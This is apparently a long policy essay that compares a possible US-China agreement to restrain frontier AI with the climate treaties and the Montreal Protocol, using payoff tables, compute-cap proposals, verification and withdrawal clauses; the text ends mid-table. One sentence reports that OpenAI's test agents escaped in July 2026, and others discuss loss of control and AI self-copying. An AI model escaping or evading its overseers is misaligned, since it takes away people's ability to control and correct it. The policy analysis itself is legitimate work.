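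If this is right, safety research should be easier to supply than emission cuts, because one successful laboratory could solve a problem for everyone. The research would achieve little, though, if governments skipped the resulting safeguards to save time. Restraint is what requires an agreement, and a single exception can do far more damage than it would with emissions. If nine of ten countries cut emissions, they still get most of the gradual benefit, whereas the care of nine laboratories may not help much if a tenth loses control of a dangerous system.

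### Two states and a race

Suppose that the United States and China each choose between restraint (keeping to a limit on frontier AI) and racing. The table shows the payoffs to one of them. The middle column gives the payoffs if the winner of the race can use what it builds, and the last column gives them if each government also fears losing control of its own system.

| What the two states do | Payoff if the winner gets a usable prize | Payoff if the racer fears its own system |
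|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other does not | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains itself and the other races | 0 | 0 |

When racing alone is worth 4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing brings 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. The ten emitters faced the same prisoners' dilemma.

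When racing alone is worth only 2, each state does best to show restraint if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. There are again two stable outcomes, and the states must find a way to reach the better one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. But the benefit they expect from cooperation is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the other. Governments could cooperate on that without limiting what their laboratories build.

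Even a state that fears its own AI system needs confidence in the other side before it holds back. With the payoffs in the last column, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. At even odds, restraint and racing are both worth 1.5 on average. Wagman argues more generally that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence could come from inspections as well as trust.

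Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This conclusion fits the table's column in which racers fear their own systems, provided that each state expects the other to hold back. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a July 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (a system that can match people at most mental tasks), argues that AI is a permanent prisoners' dilemma. The essay's main argument fits the column in which the winner gets a usable prize.

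The essay contrasts AI with overfishing and climate change, which it says start as prisoners' dilemmas and later become stag hunts. In those cases, damage builds up visibly, countries deal with each other repeatedly, and they gain less from cheating as the fishery or the climate deteriorates. The essay argues that AI has none of these features. A lead in AI may grow with use, the contest may end after one round, and rivals cannot easily see how capable or how safe a laboratory's systems are, so the temptation to race does not fade with time.

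This may be too optimistic about climate diplomacy. In Barrett's models, fear of a worsening climate does not lead countries to cooperate while the threshold remains uncertain. Three decades of mostly rising emissions fit that account better than the idea that the problem automatically becomes a stag hunt.

The essay also describes what it calls an escape hatch. Winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control the AI it has built, and racing makes control less likely. If governments came to believe this, the prisoners' dilemma would become a stag hunt. Much therefore depends on how likely governments think a loss of control is, and how bad they think it would be.

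Suppose that success in racing alone is worth 4 and losing control is worth 0. The government would then prefer mutual restraint only if it put the chance of losing control above 25%. If losing control were instead worth −20, like the climate catastrophe, a chance of just over 4% would be enough. That is close to the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey, although the comparison is loose because the survey did not ask about a state racing alone. These thresholds show that people can agree on the odds and still disagree about racing. They also show why a demonstrated failure, like the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026, could matter more than another appeal to shared interests, if officials took it as a warning about their own laboratories.

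### Power over others

A country that free rides on climate saves money but gains little power over others. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves a treaty of all ten gains 3.5, while each of the others loses 1. A state that is alone in holding back on AI falls from 3 to 0 and may never recover. This is the largest difference between the two problems, and it makes the climate analogy weakest where governments worry about military power.

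An article in Lawfare rejects the usual argument for racing, which is that the country that loses will be dominated at best and could at worst be destroyed in a one-sided war. AI Impacts predicted in 2016 that fear of a rival's strategic advantage could start a race in which governments sacrificed safety for speed. *Why AGI is not like climate change* lists an economic motive, the belief that whoever controls the first AGI will capture most of the value that automation creates. The essay adds that these claims can drive a race even if they are false, as long as leaders believe them.

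Climate talks also had some of this rivalry, but a country that loses its solar manufacturers can still buy solar panels and try to rebuild the industry later.

Leading by example is therefore more dangerous in AI than in climate policy. The European Union could cut emissions before other large economies and risk mainly money. If the United States or China stopped developing frontier AI in the hope that the other would follow, it might risk its security. Partial agreements are also less useful in AI. The self-enforcing treaty of five countries achieved half of the possible gain, but an AI pact that left out one of the two leading powers might help that power win.

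The Lawfare article argues that military rivalry is a reason to cooperate. It claims that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is, because both countries would then obtain the technology at about the same time and the balance of power would survive. The American lead is measured in months, so the contest is fairly close. But a close race can also persuade each side that one more effort would win it. The argument is therefore more convincing to a government that wants to avoid defeat than to one that wants to dominate.

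A lead might also be worth less than expected. *Why AGI is not like climate change* mentions that rivals can steal models, attack them through computer networks, or catch up by using openly released systems. Both the United States and China also have nuclear weapons, which a better AI system would not automatically neutralise. These are good reasons to put the prize below 4. A cautious defence ministry may still plan for the possibility that the lead becomes permanent, particularly if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

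### The advantage of small numbers

AI looks easier than climate mainly because fewer countries need to cooperate. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that hopes for a global approach to AI safety depend on the US and China, but that each sees the other as the problem. In the 2013 article, Barrett shows that, under common assumptions about costs and benefits, full cooperation can be self-enforcing among up to three countries even without the threat of catastrophe.

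Agreements are easier to sustain among a few countries because one that leaves cannot rely on many others to continue. The emitter that left a treaty of ten still benefited from the other nine countries' cuts. If the United States and China had a treaty on AI and one of them left, the other would race too. The country that left would then get a payoff of 1, rather than the 4 it had hoped for or the 3 it would have got by staying. Two states can therefore sustain an agreement even in a prisoners' dilemma, as long as each can respond before the other secures a lasting lead.

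A state that cheats in secret might avoid that response. Suppose that restraint brings 3, while cheating brings 4 if it succeeds and 1 if the other state discovers it in time. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of timely discovery is above one third, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation. But if leaders thought that winning the race was worth 10, the chance of discovery would have to be above about 78%. Belief in a decisive military advantage therefore makes a treaty harder to sign and raises the standard its inspectors have to meet.

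Having only a few major players may have helped on climate too. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that the world may be unable to avoid a dangerous threshold without cuts by large emitters such as China and the United States. If so, each has a reason to cut once it is confident that enough others will, although uncertainty about the threshold weakens that reason. The joint announcement by the Chinese and American presidents in 2014 showed how much two governments could settle before nearly two hundred met in Paris.

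Each of the two governments would still have to control several companies that are racing each other. Blomquist and colleagues also see a drawback in leaving cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers, because most countries use AI that others have built and would have little say in how safe it is. The two governments are also not equally placed, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pact that keeps it permanently in second place.

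An agreement between two states is also easier to destroy. The Paris Agreement survived the US withdrawals, but a limit on AI agreed only between the United States and China would end if either country left.

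## Framework treaties, binding limits and national pledges

If the United States and China decided to restrain frontier AI, they would have to choose a form for their agreement. Climate negotiators have tried three: a framework convention that leaves specific duties to later protocols, binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and national pledges subject to review under the Paris Agreement. Writers on AI have proposed a version of each. The proposals differ greatly in how much a reluctant government would have to give up.

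### Agreeing on a process first

The framework convention commits its members to keeping greenhouse gases below the level that would interfere dangerously with the climate, but it does not define that level. Members also agree to count their emissions, report on their policies and meet regularly. The text encourages rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American negotiators insisted on wording so loose that no country could clearly violate it. This wording allowed President George H. W. Bush, who opposed binding targets, to sign.

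By signing the UN climate convention in 1992, President George H. W. Bush committed the United States to a continuing negotiation. At the convention's first annual conference, in Berlin in 1995, the members decided that their existing commitments were inadequate and agreed to negotiate specific limits for rich countries by 1997. But each protocol is a new treaty that every government must ratify separately, so a government can attend all the meetings and still refuse the resulting duties, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol.

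Critics of this design usually complain that it is slow. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, note that Kyoto took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and Paris twenty-two years after it. The ozone treaties had the same two-step form, yet the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention, so the form alone does not cause the delay. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, argues that governments turn to framework conventions when they are already deadlocked. If so, the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

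Villalobos and Maas still think a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI. Without one, they expect two rival treaties could emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules loose enough to protect their lead, while China gathered developing countries around a treaty on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one treaty by making vague promises on both safety and sharing benefits. It would also let governments postpone detailed rules until they understood the technology better, which is useful because treaties with many members are very hard to amend.

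Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to keep such a treaty from being empty, with detailed duties where governments already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating shipments closely but leaving liability for a later protocol. In the AI version, the detailed part would ban certain systems, such as highly advanced ones that can plan far ahead, and an international body would check compliance from the start. The treaty would also list protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

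This assumes more agreement than governments have shown. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in which all members endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but members could do so without giving anything up. A ban on the most advanced systems would probably be the most disputed clause in the treaty, and negotiators usually leave disputed clauses for a protocol. Deadlines help only a little, since governments set a 2009 deadline for agreeing on a successor to Kyoto and missed it.

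Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, take nearly the opposite approach. To reach agreement quickly, they would put little in the convention beyond aims, principles and a yearly conference, and leave most institutions to the protocols, of which they suggest nine. The protocol on safety would come first and would sort AI systems into four tiers:

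- **Negligible risk:** no common rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers need a licence, which national authorities issue under common standards.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build the system until better safety methods reduce the risk.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a model for setting the boundaries between tiers. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how the parts of a reactor fail. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that people will lose control of an AI system, so governments would argue about which tier a system belonged in. The third tier would also require the United States to move its most valuable research into a laboratory shared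 with China. A reluctant government could avoid that by signing the convention and staying out of the protocol.

### The convention that already exists

One framework convention on AI is already open for signature. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, began negotiations on it in spring 2022. The talks lasted roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Countries outside Europe took part and may join.

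The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires members to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provides for further instruments on specific issues. Members must apply its principles to public authorities. For private companies, they may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", as long as they declare which. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and members may exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could affect people's rights. A company training a dangerous model in private would therefore mostly fall outside the treaty.

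Even this modest treaty has attracted few ratifications. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but China has not signed. The encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The 1992 climate convention needed fifty ratifications and had them within nineteen months.

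The comparison is a little unfair, because EU countries have left signing to the EU and so do not add to the total. But a treaty that most governments could satisfy with their existing laws has still not taken effect after two years, which suggests that weak duties alone do not make governments act quickly.

### Kyoto's targets and timetables

The Kyoto Protocol set an emissions limit for each rich country for the five years from 2008 to 2012. The European Union had to cut its emissions to 8% below their 1990 level and Japan to 6% below, Russia could not exceed its 1990 level, and Iceland could increase its emissions by 10%. Each limit applied to the five-year total, so a country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6% cut could emit 470 million tonnes in all, or an average of 94 million a year. To emit more, it could buy unused allowances from another country or credits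 from projects abroad.

A government that joined therefore had to accept a limit it could not change alone, outside review of its accounts, and a penalty for exceeding the limit. If the country in this example emitted 500 million tonnes and bought no credits, it would exceed its budget by 30 million tonnes. It would have to make up that amount plus 30%, or 39 million tonnes, in the next period and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

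The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target worked only against a country that had a target in the next period. Canada left the protocol, and Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets. In Doha in 2012, governments agreed on targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the members and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The Montreal Protocol has a better method for tightening limits. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already controls, and the change binds every member without a new ratification.

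### Caps on training compute

An AI version of Kyoto also needs a numerical limit, and most drafters set it on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more FLOP have generally been more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals. The table below includes some of them, along with two full drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The second was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause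 human extinction.

| Law or proposal | Oversight starts (FLOP) | Ban starts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | No ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No ban |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | 10²³, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ for a joint international laboratory |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |

Miotti's draft sets strict limits on computing power but is vague about enforcement. It bans developing, possessing or using systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the United States would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from use if it ratified the treaty. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips, negotiate "in good faith" to create an inspection agency, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty would take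 effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so the United States and China could bring it into force by themselves.

Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use but ban new training runs above about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, which MIRI's *Summary* says both American and Chinese inspectors would have to give on site. Each government could therefore veto a large amount of ordinary AI development in the other country. Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. If other measures failed, the agreement would recognise a right to attack facilities developing superintelligence. No climate treaty has come close to this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that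 the United States would lose its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that neither government is yet worried enough to agree.

In both drafts, a fixed cap would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 243 times as much compute, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the threshold in Biden's order. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring starts in the 2025 draft.

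The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough to make the limit a reasonable safeguard. After three years of algorithmic progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks.

Carbon limits do not loosen like this, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2012 warmed the planet about as much as one emitted in 1990. A country that used energy more efficiently could meet its Kyoto target more easily without weakening the target.

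Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites, but would exempt narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. They worry more about sudden advances than about the steady trend. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute in one step by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Governments have restricted research before, most notably on nuclear weapons, but the Kyoto Protocol never required them to stop scientists from working on a subject.

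The other way to keep the cap from loosening is to revise it repeatedly. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that governments revise thresholds every couple of months. Under the 2025 proposal, a technical body could revise them without a new treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's members can. Its director could also change a threshold for thirty days in an emergency. But the United States and China could each veto a revision, and a deadlock would loosen the cap because algorithms keep improving. Under Kyoto, a deadlock over new targets left the old ones just as strict until they expired.

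Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes audit developers above a threshold. The institutes could pause a project if they found the risk unacceptable. A reluctant government would find this easier to accept than a ban. But the institutes would need tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and Britain's institute says current tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

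### Pledges in Paris and at the AI summits

The Paris Agreement is stricter about procedure than about emissions. Every five years, each government must submit a target that goes beyond its last one and take measures aimed at meeting it, but it has no legal duty to succeed. Governments report on their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Governments also assess their joint progress every five years, starting in 2023, before setting new targets. A committee helps countries that fall behind but cannot punish them.

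On the last day of the Paris conference, US negotiators found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets. They had the word changed to "should", because a legal duty might have required the Senate's consent.

Even the procedural duties have proved hard to enforce. New targets were due in February 2025, but Finke reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September.

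The AI summits have produced pledges without most of this procedure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list the main government pledges. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union affirmed that frontier AI must be developed safely. In Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to work towards common thresholds for severe risks and to connect their AI safety institutes. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, made more specific promises in Seoul. They said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. Several companies had published such a policy by the Paris summit nine months later, but several others had not.

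These company policies resemble Paris targets in that each company sets its own. But no rule prevents a company from weakening its policy later, and nobody regularly assesses the policies together. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. That is sensible for one company, but if every company did the same, the least careful one could lower the standard for all. The closest thing to the Paris reviews is the G7's voluntary code of conduct, under which companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers.

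The Harvard International Review article that calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" proposes a binding treaty, which would be stricter than the Paris Agreement itself. A treaty that closely followed the Paris Agreement would only oblige governments to publish their limits for AI companies, report on how companies were observing them, and strengthen them over time. The United States and China could both accept that without stopping any project, though they would have to reveal more about their laboratories.

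A faithful copy of the Paris Agreement would also be hard to review. UNEP can add up climate pledges and compare the total with what the temperature goal requires because the pledges are all in tonnes, but nobody can add a promise to test models for help with biological weapons to a promise to secure data centres. The five-year cycle is also far too slow. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 99% between rounds of targets.

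Pledges may be more useful as preparation for a stricter agreement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes starting with a minimum set of national measures, including registering models and setting tripwires (agreed warning signs that trigger a response), and adding verification later. MIRI describes a similar path to its proposed treaty. The United States and China would first track their chips at home and promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then notify each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits while jointly testing ways to verify them. Better reporting would help more with AI than it has with the climate, because the two governments know much less about each other's AI laboratories than about each other's power stations.

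### What inspectors could count

Anyone with reliable fuel statistics can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions, because burning a tonne of a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of the gas. Governments tax fuel and companies trade it, so many people besides climate officials keep records of it, and satellites provide a further check. These estimates can still be wrong. In 2015, new official data showed that China had burned up to 17% more coal in some years than it had reported. The revision became public only weeks before the Paris conference but did not disrupt it, because a large error in one country's accounts changes the expected warming only slightly.

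Compute also has a physical basis. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An inspectorate could therefore record new chips as they left the factory. Chips that companies already own would be harder to find, and Scher and colleagues propose searching for them with sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

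They also argue that even a small unregistered share could be dangerous, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's total. An inspectorate that found 95% of all chips would do very well by the standards of climate accounting, but the remaining 5% might be enough for a forbidden training run.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what the chips are doing. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, and only the first counts towards a cap on training. Tamper-proof chips that can report their own use are still at an early stage of development, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Governments would be reluctant to allow this at facilities that also do military or commercial work. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,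 Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Research is even harder to inspect. A better training method can fit in a short document and be discovered without using much electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. These measures might expose a large secret programme, but a small group of researchers could probably escape notice.

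A cap on training also does not restrict models that already exist. Newer systems often perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, and developers disagree about whether a threshold should count that compute. Scher and colleagues warn that if companies train a model capable of automating much of AI research before an agreement is in place, governments will have to control how people run that model as well as how they train its successors. That would require much more intrusive inspections.

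Governments could instead limit capabilities directly, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves to other computers without help. Such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved. Finke thinks it may be possible but notes that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion. Finke calls it promising to set a limit that is easier to verify, such as a cap on compute, and agree on conditions for relaxing it. Inspectors are therefore better off measuring compute, although it indicates danger only indirectly.

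### Leaving, and knowing when to stop

The Paris Agreement lets a member leave for any reason after a period of notice, and it does not specify when the agreement should end. That suits a treaty whose remaining members lose little in the short run when one leaves. An AI agreement would also need a provision specifying when its purpose has been achieved, because governments would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could resume development. None of the earlier treaties that Finke surveyed has such a provision.

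Finke distinguishes a country's withdrawal from a *relaxation condition*, an agreed test for raising the cap on compute. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, and have worked in earlier treaties. No candidate does well on all four:

- **Fixed time limit:** easy to verify and common in treaties, but it ignores whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the time preparing to race when it expired.
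- **No serious AI incidents for some years:** fairly easy to check, but good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence about more powerful ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately.
- **Enough progress in safety research and public preparedness:** closest to the real aim, but experts have not agreed on what would be enough.

Finke recommends combining the first and third. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties began with research and added restrictions later, but Finke puts the restrictions first because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer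 was thinning.

Kyoto is a reason to worry about the fifth year, because its first targets also expired on a fixed date and the talks on what should follow ended in failure at Copenhagen. If an extension needed everyone's consent, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse any conditions and wait for the cap to expire. A safer rule would keep the cap in force until the members agreed to change it, although governments would be more reluctant to sign such a treaty.

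Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement began to build one, a member that gave notice at once could still keep ahead of it. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and a statement of reasons, as arms control treaties often do, while MIRI's requires twelve months' notice.

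These notice periods differ because a short one protects members from an outsider that is racing ahead, while a long one protects them from the member that leaves. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and many governments still do not accept that it left legally. MIRI's draft tries to use its twelve-month notice period to make sure that a departing country cannot go on to build superintelligence. It obliges that country to cooperate, but a government that leaves in order to resume development has a strong reason to refuse.

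Some proposals would therefore prepare for a breach before any country gives notice of withdrawal. Finke mentions designs in which members jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI data centres, so that any member could halt development in the others by withholding its key. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist. Without it, the main deterrent to leaving would be damage to a country's reputation, which has not kept the United States in the Paris Agreement.

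## Trade penalties, payments and shared benefits

A damaged reputation is a weak deterrent, but governments have stronger ones. They can withhold trade from countries that refuse to join an agreement. They can also pay countries to join. The members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol did both, and have ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### How governments phased out CFCs

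In 1928, chemists developed gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace more hazardous refrigerants. By mid-century, manufacturers used them in air conditioners, plastics and hair spray. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

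The United States made and used about a third of the world's CFCs, and its industry resisted controls, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Government experts began drafting a treaty in 1982 but could not agree on cuts, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained none. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The name "ozone hole" caught the public's attention, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause.

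Companies stopped opposing controls once they thought them inevitable. American producers also feared that without a treaty, the US government would restrict them but not their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped bring about the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

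In September 1987 governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. Governments then tightened the deadlines twice, requiring rich countries to stop almost entirely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the rules on trade with non-members. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those too. They could not subsidise exports to non-members of equipment for making CFCs, but could still help them recycle the chemicals or develop alternatives. The current text extends the import ban to each group of chemicals that members later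 brought under control.

A country that had not joined could avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits, so the penalty depended on what it did to the ozone layer rather than on whether it had signed.

A ban like this changes the result for the ten countries in the earlier example, where a cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 and brings every country 1. Suppose each country also earns 1 from trade with each other country, and members trade only with members. A country that joins loses a net 3.5 on its cut and gives up its trade with outsiders, but keeps its trade with members. If six others have joined, joining leaves it with six trading partners instead of three, and the extra 3 does not cover the 3.5. If seven others have joined, it has seven partners instead of two, and the extra 5 is more than the 3.5, so it is better off joining.

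From then on, the remaining countries lose more by refusing each time another joins. Once all ten have joined, a country that left would save 3.5 and lose 9. But no country wants to join first, because the first member would give up all its trade and pay for its cut as well. The negotiators in Montreal avoided this problem by requiring at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the world's controlled chemicals to ratify the protocol before it could take effect.

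### Paying for the switch

The trade ban was a smaller threat to China and India than to most developing countries, because both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. India worried about depending on rich countries for CFC substitutes, while rich countries worried about losing control of their patents.

In London in 1990, members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra expense of using a substitute instead of a CFC. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs it, and decisions need a majority of both groups. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center, which credits the fund with attracting China to the amended protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

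Members have been lenient with countries that fall behind. A government can report its own failure and ask for more time and help, and a committee of ten countries names those that miss their targets. Cheating has still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of the chemical CFC-11, eight years after the last deadline for ending its production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government acted against some of the offenders. Scientists could detect this production from air samples, but they could not detect a secret AI training run that way.

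Every country has ratified the protocol, and production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 99%. CFCs last for decades, so their concentrations have declined only slowly since about 2000 (Steinbrecht, 2026). The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) reports that the long-term recovery is still on track.

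The trade ban, the fund and the substitutes arrived within a few years of each other, so their separate contributions are hard to judge. The early members probably needed the substitutes most, and the fund seems to have mattered most to China and India.

### A small industry with a replacement ready

People have proposed the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy since 1987. Charles Sabel and David Victor did so again in *Fixing the Climate*, and a reply in Boston Review makes the usual objection. Only a few companies made CFCs, which were used in a fairly narrow set of goods, and the biggest companies could earn more from the replacements. The world's CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, while the oil and gas industry had revenues of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. Oil companies lack a more profitable product to switch to, so they have fought climate policy far harder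 and longer. *Do Montreal! A Review Article* (2023) adds that consumers hardly noticed the change of chemicals, whereas much of climate policy requires them to change how they live.

The objection is strong against the idea that a well-designed treaty can overcome an industry of any size. It is weaker against the trade ban itself, which penalizes countries that refuse to join, whatever the product. But to deter a country, the penalty has to exceed what it saves by refusing, which is a great deal for fossil fuels.

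### Who owes what on climate

The 1992 climate convention favoured developing countries in a different way. Under its principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, rich countries should act first, and how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on the money and technology that rich ones provide. An annex lists the countries with the heavier duties, and Kyoto set emission limits only for countries on a nearly identical list. No country can be added to the convention's list without its consent, so China stayed off it even after becoming the largest emitter.

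Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries received money and a ten-year delay, but they also accepted binding deadlines. UNEP, as quoted by the Stimson Center, calls this "equal but differentiated responsibilities". A climate treaty with this structure might have met the Senate's first condition in 1997.

The Paris Agreement kept the principle but dropped the fixed lists. It added the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which Chinese and American negotiators had worked out for their 2014 announcement. This let China accept the same reporting system as the United States without giving up its claim that rich countries owe more.

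Money remained a source of resentment. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first delivered it in 2022. The Multilateral Fund collected $5 billion over three decades, a twentieth of the amount promised for one year. Rich countries could easily afford to pay for new refrigerants, but they have never come close to paying to replace fossil fuels.

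### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for a way to penalize climate free riders. He first worked out what countries would do without any agreement. Each would set a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Given the actual sizes of countries, the average price would be about 12% of the best level for the world. Voluntary agreements without penalties help only a little. Ten equal-sized countries, for example, would form five pairs, raising the price from 10% of the best level to 20%.

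Members of Nordhaus's club would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, using a tax, tradable permits or both. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods that have nothing to do with carbon. Nordhaus tested four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10%, in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any of the four carbon prices.

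| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if every region joins | Tariff that secures nearly all the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
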